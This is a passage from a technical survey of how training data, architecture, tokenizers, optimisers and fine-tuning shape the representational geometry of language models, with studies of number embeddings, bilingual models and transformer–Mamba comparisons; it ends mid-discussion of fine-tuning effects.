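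Storan and colleagues found a similar pattern in how seven language models represent stars and other celestial objects. In five of the models, the main patterns in the hidden states matched the waves that the theory predicts for points on a sphere. Word vectors built from only four astronomy books showed a weaker version of the same arrangement, with an average cosine of 0.55 to the objects' true positions. So far, the theory explains the similarities between models better than their differences, because it predicts the same shape wherever the text has the same symmetry.

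### How often a fact must appear

PMI removes the effect of a word's overall frequency, but frequency still influences how a model represents a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", which link a subject to an object through a relation. They tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's own computation for a whole relation:

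$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the subject at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation. They then used the map to change the hidden state of "Miles Davis" to make the model answer "guitar", and counted how often such changes worked. They treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect linearity.

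Relations reached this level once their subjects and objects had occurred together often enough, regardless of when in training this happened. The threshold was an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations whose pairs were common enough already had a good linear map at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion of about two trillion tokens. The success rate correlated more strongly with the frequency of the pairs (0.82) than with that of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

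A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Two models might therefore answer the same questions equally well while only one represents the relation linearly. A steering direction could then fail to transfer between them.

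These thresholds are consistent with the one-coordinate example in the previous section, where common concepts got their own directions and rare ones shared them. The smallest model's higher threshold is also consistent with that example, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. Merullo and colleagues also observed frequencies rather than changing them, so relations with common pairs, such as countries and their largest cities, may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency.

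How well the linear maps work can also be used to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor to do this for OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J, which had different training data. For GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. The geometry evidently carries information about the training data that the answers alone don't reveal. Individual estimates could still be far off. For the constellation Boötes, the predictor estimated almost a million occurrences when there were 2,817.

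### Structure that comes from language itself

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on different scales are strongly correlated. People who rate something as soft, for example, tend to rate it as kind too. Three underlying dimensions capture much of the variation: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in token embeddings.

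They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. After excluding unsuitable items, they had 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the results to get a direction. A word's score on the scale was the cosine between its embedding and that direction.

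In the Gemma 3 models, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations among the scales matched more closely. The researchers correlated each pair of scales across the words, once using the survey ratings and once using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's scores, and then compared the two sets of correlations. This is a form of RSA with scales in place of inputs. The result was 0.82, or 0.73 when the model's correlations were calculated over its whole vocabulary. The angles between the model's directions also matched the survey, with a correlation of 0.76.

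Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with about 11% expected if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good, as in the survey. Gemma's second dimension was closer to vividness than to strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, and the third roughly matched activity.

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns. Three developers using different designs and data are unlikely to have produced the same structure by chance, so it most likely comes from regularities in the language that all their models learn from. If so, the overlap between "soft" and "kind" is more than a side effect of superposition. Mathematically forcing such directions apart lowered agreement with human ratings by about 20%. The study can't show whether the regularities come from language itself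 or from the world people write about, and its survey covered only one country.

The overlap also affects the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The model became more likely to answer "kind". Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

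### Models that share part of their data

If geometry comes from the training text, models should become more alike as they share more of it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by controlling how much training data pairs of models shared. Their language models were small GPT-type networks, built with the program nanoGPT, that could process only 256 tokens at a time.

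In one experiment, researchers split a corpus, either Shakespeare or TinyStories (a collection of simple children's stories), into 80 equal blocks and trained two models on equal numbers of blocks. They varied the share of blocks the models had in common from none to all. CKA between the models rose with the overlap, both on new text from the same corpus and on Wikipedia text that neither model had seen.

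In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained each model on up to three corpora, drawn from a set that included stories, computer code, Shakespeare and textbooks. They treated predicting each kind of text as a separate task. CKA again rose with the number of corpora two models shared. But models that share a corpus also train on the same sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the data.

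One experiment separated the effects of training data and task, but only with image classifiers. Two classifiers saw the same pictures, each with a digit, a shape and a colour, but learned different labels, so one might name the shape and the other the digit. Their representations were more similar, as measured by CKA, when the labels had more in common, so the task can affect similarity even when the data stays the same. It is not obvious how to separate data from task for language models, because the pretraining text also determines what the model has to predict.

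Li and colleagues caution that their models are too small to support conclusions about today's large ones. The size of the corpora may matter more than the size of the models. In a small corpus, one block can noticeably change how often two words occur together. Two separate samples of a trillion words from the same websites would have nearly identical counts for all but rare words. If counts determine much of the geometry, large models trained on the same kinds of sources might have similar spaces even if they shared no documents. Li and colleagues did not test this. They also compared only models with the same architecture, and did not correct the CKA scores for chance.

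### Adding a second language

A model that learns English alongside Chinese may arrange its English concepts differently from one that learns only English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same design, tokenizer and source of English text. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

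The researchers used 3,000 common English words to find the best rotation between two models (orthogonal Procrustes). They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as individual–collective or red–white. For one contrast, the disagreement between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\,x_w^A\cdot u^A - x_w^B\cdot u^B\right|$$

where $x_w$ is the vector of concept $w$ and $u$ is the direction of the contrast, with length 1. From this they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. A positive result means that the second language came with a larger difference than a change of seed.

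| What the two models have in common | English documents | English-only model: training steps | Bilingual model: steps in English + other language | Median difference beyond seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 | 1,500 + 1,500 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 | 1,500 + 1,500 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 | 1,500 + 1,500 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 | 1,500 + 1,500 | 0.32 |

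The difference was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons, although the uncertainty was large for some languages. It was close to zero in the token embeddings and largest in the middle layers. Two models can therefore have similar token embeddings for English words and still represent the same concepts differently in the middle layers.

A bilingual model must either train for longer than the English-only model or see less English, so no comparison can match both. Extra training could explain the first two rows of the table, and less English could explain the last two. A useful control would be a model trained on English and, in place of the second language, the same amount of other material, such as computer code. There is some evidence that the choice of second language matters, because different languages moved the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast. The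 amount of training can't explain this, because it was the same for all the bilingual models. But the twelve examples in the study were chosen to show such reversals, and the estimate of normal variation between seeds is based on only three pairs of models.

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why the middle layers are affected most. They invented languages in which a tree of rules generates each sentence. The upper rules determine something like the meaning, and the lower ones turn it into words. Two languages shared the upper rules but had different lower rules and no words in common, so translating a sentence kept the upper part of its tree and replaced the rest.

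An ideal reader predicts the next word in such a language by working up from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. The researchers calculated what each step would look like in a network and compared it with small trained transformers. In both, translations had the most similar neighbours in the middle layers. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels of rules. It also appeared between two models that had each learned only one of the languages, so models can develop similar neighbourhoods without sharing any words.

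Mukherjee and colleagues found that a second language has the most influence in a model's middle layers, as would be expected if real models also process abstract content there. The invented languages oversimplify this, because their upper levels are identical by design. Real languages probably don't share all their concepts in this way, since speakers of different European languages give different examples of "landscape".

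Similar neighbourhoods also don't guarantee that two languages use the same directions. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, a model used common directions for both languages only when its training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two. A classifier trained on one language could then work on the other without retraining. How developers combine languages in the data may therefore matter, as well as how much of each they include.

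### Domains and cultures

Few studies vary the subject matter of the training text while keeping the model design fixed, and those that do mostly measure something other than the positions of concepts. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) compares models pretrained on seven specialised corpora across nine tasks. The closer a corpus was to the text of a task, the more the representations improved for that task. This shows that the domain affects how useful a space is, but not which concepts moved.

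*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of small models pretrained on different corpora. The scores measure how evenly the output vectors spread through the space. Two models could have the same scores but place different words next to one another, so this comparison can't settle the question either.

The effect of culture is even harder to isolate, because culture usually changes together with language. Ukrainian text differs from English text in grammar and vocabulary, and also in the places, holidays and politics it mentions. Any of these differences could shift the position of an English concept in a bilingual model's semantic space. Researchers could separate the effects of culture and language by training identical models on English text from Britain, India and Nigeria, matched for topic and amount. No such experiment with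 modern language models seems to have been published.

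## Architecture, tokenizer and optimiser

Two models trained on the same text could still end up with different semantic spaces. They might differ in architecture, which determines how information passes between tokens and between layers; in tokenizer, which determines where the text is split; or in optimiser, which turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. Released models often differ in all three at once, so the clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained to separate their effects.

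### How information moves through a model

At each position in a transformer, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the text so far, with weights that depend on the current token. A transformer has to store all those vectors, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

A recurrent model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Mamba belongs to a newer group of recurrent designs called state-space models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, describe its update, which in simplified form is

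$$s_i = a_i \circ s_{i-1} + b_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of $a_i$ set how much of each old entry to keep, and $b_i$ is what the current token adds. If an entry of $a_i$ were always 0.9, a contribution from 50 tokens ago would shrink to about half a percent of its original size. Mamba computes $a_i$ from the text, so it can keep an entry almost unchanged for a long time and then clear it.

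Whether attention or a state-space model is more efficient depends on the task. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that a state-space model does as well as attention with less memory on one task, but needs exponentially greater width on another.

Transformers and Mamba models can still arrive at similar solutions. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again. In a transformer, one attention component adds information about "Marie" to the vector for "Curie". At the second "Marie", another component reads from that vector and makes "Curie" more likely. Wang and colleagues found a close equivalent in a small Mamba model by replacing parts of its computation with values from a slightly different text and observing how the prediction changed. Mamba combines "Marie" and "Curie"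 with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last four tokens, and writes the pair into its state. It does so one token late, at the word after "Curie", and the researchers don't know why.

Comparisons of hidden states usually leave out this recurrent state, so they can miss information that a recurrent model has stored but not yet used.

Both transformers and Mamba have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. A token's embedding can then pass through many layers largely intact. Without residual connections, every layer has to reproduce any information that later layers use. Training also becomes harder, because the error signal has to pass back through every layer. If each of 12 layers halved the signal, only 1/4,096 of it would reach the embeddings.

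### Which pieces get a vector

A tokenizer determines which pieces of text have their own embedding. The model builds its representation of any other text from several tokens, and that representation exists only in the hidden states.

Tokenizers differ in which numbers they represent as a single token. The Llama 3 tokenizer has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. The model therefore looks up one vector for 913 but combines two for 472913. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the whole numbers below 1,000. The two models' token embeddings can be compared only for numbers that are a single token in both.

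Numbers also have properties that researchers can check exactly, such as whether they are even and which digit they end in. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these properties to study how architecture, optimiser, tokenizer and data affect a model's semantic space.

### Fourier spikes and mod-T probes

Write $e(n)$ for the token embedding of the number $n$, and list the embeddings of 0 to 999 in order. If a coordinate rises and falls every ten numbers, it depends on the last digit. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the list repeats with a given period $T$. The result is called the power at that period:

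$$\text{power}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of embeddings (1,000). A Fourier spike at period $T$ means that power is higher at $T$ than at nearby periods.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama, DeepSeek-V3, Mamba and older word vectors. The spikes also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than neighbouring numbers.

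A mod-$T$ probe tests whether a model's space separates numbers by their remainder after division by $T$. It is a linear classifier that tries to predict the remainder from $e(n)$. For $T=10$ the remainder is the last digit, and for $T=2$ it shows whether the number is odd or even. Fu and colleagues report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

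Kappa is a percentage here, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At $T=10$, a kappa of 85.4 means the probe gets the last digit right for about 87% of numbers.

A spike does not guarantee that a probe will succeed. The following example uses Fu and colleagues' construction with only six numbers and embeddings of one coordinate:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
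| Model B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both models, the coordinates of the odd numbers average 1 higher than those of the even numbers, so the power at period 2 is the same (1.5). With a single coordinate, a linear probe for odd and even is a threshold. In model A, a threshold of 0.6 separates the two classes perfectly. In model B, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly. If the pattern continued to 1,000 numbers, the best threshold would classify 501 correctly.

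The models differ in their within-class scatter, which is the variance of the numbers around the average of their own class. It is about 0.007 in model A and 67 in model B. In a space with many coordinates, classes are easy to separate if some direction $v$ has a lot of variance between the classes and little within them:

$$\max_v \frac{v^{\top} S_B\, v}{v^{\top} S_W\, v}$$

$S_B$ and $S_W$ are the between-class and within-class variance matrices. Fourier power at period $T$ and its harmonics determines the total between-class variance, but not whether that variance lies along directions where within-class variance is also large. Fourier power is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model can use, and so is the third measure of salience, the share of variance along a concept's direction.

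### Same text, different designs

Fu and colleagues trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, all with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent designs. AdamW is a standard optimiser that scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts whole weight matrices so that the change has about the same size in every direction. The table gives kappa for the last digit ($T=10$):

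| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

All six models had nearly identical Fourier spectra. Muon gave better separation in the transformer and Gated DeltaNet. AdamW did better in Mamba-2, but only by 3.4 points, which is weak evidence that this architecture favours AdamW.

In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the token embeddings, and Muon updated only the other weight matrices. The choice of optimiser must therefore have affected the number embeddings indirectly, by changing how the rest of the network trained. The learning rate for those other matrices was also ten times higher with Muon than with AdamW, so differences between the runs may not be due to the optimiser alone.

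The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe stayed at chance. Its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, kappa rose to 39 at $T=10$ and 85 at $T=2$.

It is unclear why residual connections help. Two facts count against the explanation that they strengthen a weak error signal at the bottom of a deep network. An LSTM with four layers did no better than one with 12, and all these models use the same vectors for input and output, so the embeddings receive an error signal directly from the prediction. The LSTM also had fewer parameters outside its embeddings than the other models (101 million, compared with about 185 million) and lacked their normalisation. Still, adding residual connections while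 keeping the rest of the design had an effect, which is good evidence that they matter.

Separation also depends on the divisor $T$. In the transformer trained with Muon, kappa was 96.1 at $T=2$ but only 63.5 at $T=5$, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. A linear probe for $T=5$ has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, which is difficult if the model places them far apart. The space can therefore contain information that a linear probe has difficulty recovering.

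### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and Muon but changed the training to find out which regularities in the text produce the separation. In some runs, they limited how many tokens the model could see at once. In others, they used the attention mask to divide the text into segments and limited how many number tokens each segment contained. They also replaced the numbers, either with a sequence of numbers from other documents or with numbers drawn at random according to their overall frequency.

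| Change to training | Kappa at $T=10$ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| At most one number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | About 0 |

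The Fourier spikes survive every change, including the last one, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Separating the last digits requires information about context. Swapping numbers between documents keeps realistic runs of numbers but breaks their link to the surrounding words, and kappa falls from 85.4 to 28.8. Allowing only one number per segment keeps the link to the words but prevents the model from relating one number to another. Each kind of evidence produces some separation by itself, but far less than the unaltered text does.

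The experiment doesn't separate these sources perfectly, because limiting the numbers in a segment also shortens the context. But context must matter in some form, which is consistent with the co-occurrence theory in the previous section. On the same text, word2vec reached a kappa of 29.3, and vectors built directly from pointwise mutual information reached 27.1. The transformer evidently extracts more from the text than these methods, even with only one number per segment.

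The difference also affects later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these transformers further to add six- and nine-digit numbers, the one that had seen the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers.

### Addition with one token or several

Models can also learn to separate numbers by remainder when trained only on arithmetic, provided the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and therefore up to three tokens, kappa was almost perfect at $T=2$, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. Kappa stayed near chance when all the numbers and sums were below 1,000 and therefore took one token each.

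The likely reason is that a model has to add in groups of three digits. To compute 472,913 + 105,208, it adds 913 and 208, writes 121 as the last group of the answer and carries 1. Each group of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000. That remainder also determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000.

In the single-token additions, the sum never exceeds 999, so the model can solve them without computing remainders. What it learned varied with the optimiser and the random seed. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new additions after a long period of memorising, while another never did.

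The two tasks also differ in the amount of data, since there are only about 500,000 single-token additions and the models were trained on each about a thousand times. A further experiment changed the tokenizer but kept the task, six-digit addition, the same. The model learned to separate remainders when tokens had up to three digits, but not when most numbers were a single token. This is better evidence for the effect of the tokenizer, although the second tokenizer's much larger vocabulary also means that each token appears less often in training.

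The number base matters too. On additions in base 15, the model separated remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, it separated none of the remainders tested. Fu and colleagues explain that 10 and 15 are each the product of two numbers with no common factor, so the task splits into two smaller independent ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2. But adding in base 16 also requires computing remainders, and the remainder after division by 16 determines whether a number is odd or even. If the model failed to separate odd numbers from even ones, the need to compute remainders can't be the whole explanation.

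### Where released models agree and differ

The differences between architectures at 10 billion tokens largely disappear in released models, at least for the last digit. Fu and colleagues applied the same probes to eight released models, and the table shows six of them. Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B are state-space models and the others are transformers. A negative kappa means the probe did worse than chance.

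| Model | Parameters | $T=10$ | $T=3$ | $T=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The models differ much more when the last digit doesn't determine the remainder. Mamba-2.8B separates multiples of 3 from other numbers almost perfectly, while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B does so only moderately well. Llama-3-8B does much better than Llama-3.2-3B. Neither architecture nor size alone explains the pattern, and the models also differ in training data. Only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, does well at $T=7$.

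### One-way and two-way attention

Transformers can also differ in the direction of attention, which is causal (left to right) in chat models and bidirectional in encoders such as BERT. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared three causal models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with the bidirectional encoder of FLAN-T5-base.

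In the middle layers, CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between pairs of causal models, but only from 0.013 to 0.11 between a causal model and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architecture type predicted similarity better than the developer or source of training data did.

The four models support little of that conclusion. Each comes from a different developer, so the study cannot show how much a shared developer would matter. FLAN-T5, the only encoder in the study, also differs from the causal models in training objective and data, so its low scores may not come from the direction of attention.

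Another problem is that mutual nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 among the causal models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA fell from 0.81 to 0.82 with random weights to about 0.01 after training, whereas neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large coordinates distorted CKA in the trained models. If so, the evidence for an effect of architecture depends on the less trustworthy measure.

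The study also tested whether related words and synonyms lie close together within each model, using 12 pairs of each. Related words are linked by topic, as "doctor" and "hospital" are, while synonyms mean almost the same thing. Related words were significantly closer than chance at all five tested layers in Qwen2 and Mistral, and at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, the result was borderline at most layers. Synonyms were significantly closer than chance at every tested layer only in Mistral, but also at the last layer in Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

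Cárdenas Piepereit takes this as a sign that three of the models depend more on which words occur together than on shared meaning. That is possible, but synonyms also occur in similar contexts, so co-occurrence should bring them together too. Twelve pairs is also a small sample, and some of the synonyms may be rare words that the tokenizers split into several pieces, which could lower their similarity.

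In the final experiments, Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one model could use another's hidden states by training a small network for each pair of models to convert one's middle-layer states into the other's. When both models were causal, the converted state was closest to the right one for 45 to 50% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% by chance. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

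Placing a converted state inside the other model while it wrote an answer had much less effect. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the answer resembled the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the state came from a different question. Transfers to Mistral never succeeded. In one trial, the original question asked for the square of 9 and Phi-3's answer was about the area of a triangle, so the general subject may have carried over without the question itself. The 30 trials came from only ten questions, and the result was barely significant.

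### A different overall shape with similar neighbours

Transformers and state-space models are a better comparison because some share a tokenizer. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared Pythia with Mamba and Falcon with FalconMamba at similar sizes, using about 500,000 tokens of text. A single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance in the transformers' hidden states, while the variance in the state-space models was spread much more evenly.

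Attention seems to be responsible. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction's share rises after each attention layer and falls over the Mamba layers that follow. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separate models, because everything else about the model and its training is the same.

The dominant direction does not appear to hold more knowledge. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to identify facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital from hidden states. Removing the directions with the most variance lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both designs, and both needed about the same number of dimensions to represent these facts.

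To stop the dominant direction from determining CKA, the researchers rescaled each space so that general text had equal variance in every direction. The two designs still differed considerably on general text, but were much more alike on sentences about a single type of fact. Their tokens also shared many nearest neighbours at corresponding depths. This local agreement with Mamba appeared within the first 4% of Pythia's training, while the overall shape of Pythia's space took about 25% of training to settle.

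Part of the local agreement may come from repeated tokens. The hidden states for facts came from the last token of the answer, so all sentences with the answer "Europe" ended at the same token. In ordinary text, the nearest neighbours of one "the" may likewise be other instances of "the". A comparison limited to different words with related meanings would be more informative.

### Matching features

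Wang and colleagues looked for features shared by Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and recorded how strongly each feature responded to a million tokens. They then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature.

| Pythia features compared with | Mean best correlation |
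|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained with a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a retrained autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model did not find exactly the same features, so 0.81 is a more realistic upper limit than 1. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba hardly matched, as expected if each model spreads its concepts over different coordinates.

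The true effect of architecture could be somewhat larger. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so the search had twice as many features to choose from in Mamba, which tends to raise the best correlation. The average also combines kinds of feature that matched to different degrees. Features with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, and a shared tokenizer makes those easy to match. Features for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in such a pair might respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

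Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba. Wang and colleagues found similar results with RWKV, another recurrent design.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, repeated this kind of comparison with Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens and found no systematic divergence. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features are near the top of the alignment range. That figure is hard to reconcile with the many weak matches that Wang and colleagues found, and a measure that rates almost every feature as aligned may be unable to detect differences.

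### Matching predictions

Architecture also seems to have little effect on the probabilities small models assign to words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same sequences in the same order, with the same tokenizer and six seeds per architecture. They recorded the log-probability each model assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93 both between any two architectures and between seeds of the same architecture.

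All three designs also went through the same phases in training. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: how common the word was, how often it followed the previous four words in the training text, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. The models initially relied mainly on word frequency. The preceding words then came to matter more and frequency less, until the balance stabilised. Larger Pythia and GPT-2 models went through the same phases, although at different times. At their peak, the three quantities together explained 86–98% of the variation, depending on the model.

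Word frequency accounts for much of this agreement. At step 80, the models have barely begun to use context, and any two models that have learned how common each word is will give correlated probabilities. The results are also limited to models of 130 to 169 million parameters, and the Mamba and RWKV models were trained on about two billion tokens.

Like Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of seeds, this study measured only predictions, so it is more relevant to emphasis than to geometry. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, which could include consistent differences on particular concepts. But models of the same design trained from different seeds may differ by as much, so a difference between two architectures would have to recur across several seeds to count as an effect of design.

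## Fine-tuning

A base model has learned only to continue raw text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards. The chat model keeps the base model's architecture and tokenizer and starts from its weights, so any difference between their semantic spaces comes from the extra training. The two are also easier to compare than unrelated models because their coordinates start out identical. Researchers can take the cosine between a concept's directions in the two models without first fitting a map between their spaces.

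### What each stage changes in the weights

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, has the same objective as pretraining but uses example answers to instructions. Training raises the probability of each token $w$ in the example. With plain gradient descent, one step changes that token's output vector by

$$\Delta u_w = \eta\,(1-p(w))\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ the last hidden state. A token that already has a probability of 99% moves its vector only a fiftieth as far as one with a probability of 50%.

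Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or another model preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability before this stage, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises more, relative to the starting model, than the rejected answer's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

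*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares the weights of released models before and after each training stage. Instruction tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes DPO, left between 68.5 and 96% unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights. The paper attributes this mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which fits the factor $1-p(w)$ above. Penalties for moving away from the starting model had little effect on the share of unchanged weights.

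Some weights may appear unchanged only because of rounding. These models store weights in a format whose possible values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes can be lost. The changes that remain are spread over nearly all the weight matrices and can affect almost every direction in the space. The space may therefore have changed even if few weights did.

Fine-tuning probably also leaves a model's semantic space mostly the same because it is short compared with pretraining on trillions of tokens. Chat answers use largely the same words and concepts as other text, so a model can learn to write them without rearranging what it already represents.

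### Three kinds of change

Fine-tuning can change which concepts a model emphasises by moving concepts relative to one another, by activating them more or less strongly, or by changing how later parts of the model read them out. The two-number model can undergo each change separately. The probabilities below are averages over its four texts.

| Change | Distance from "The cat" to "The dog" | "meowed" | "barked" | "slept" |
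|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 44.1% | 44.1% | 11.7% |
| Moving: halve the species coordinate | 1 | 37.8% | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Activation: add 1 to every species coordinate | 2 | 16.7% | 65.8% | 17.6% |
| Readout: move the output vector of "slept" to (0, 1) | 2 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 25.7% |

Adding 1 to every text's species coordinate makes the texts more dog-like and "barked" much more likely. This kind of shift doesn't change CKA, or RSA with straight-line distances, so researchers have to compare the two models' average positions along the concept's direction to detect it.

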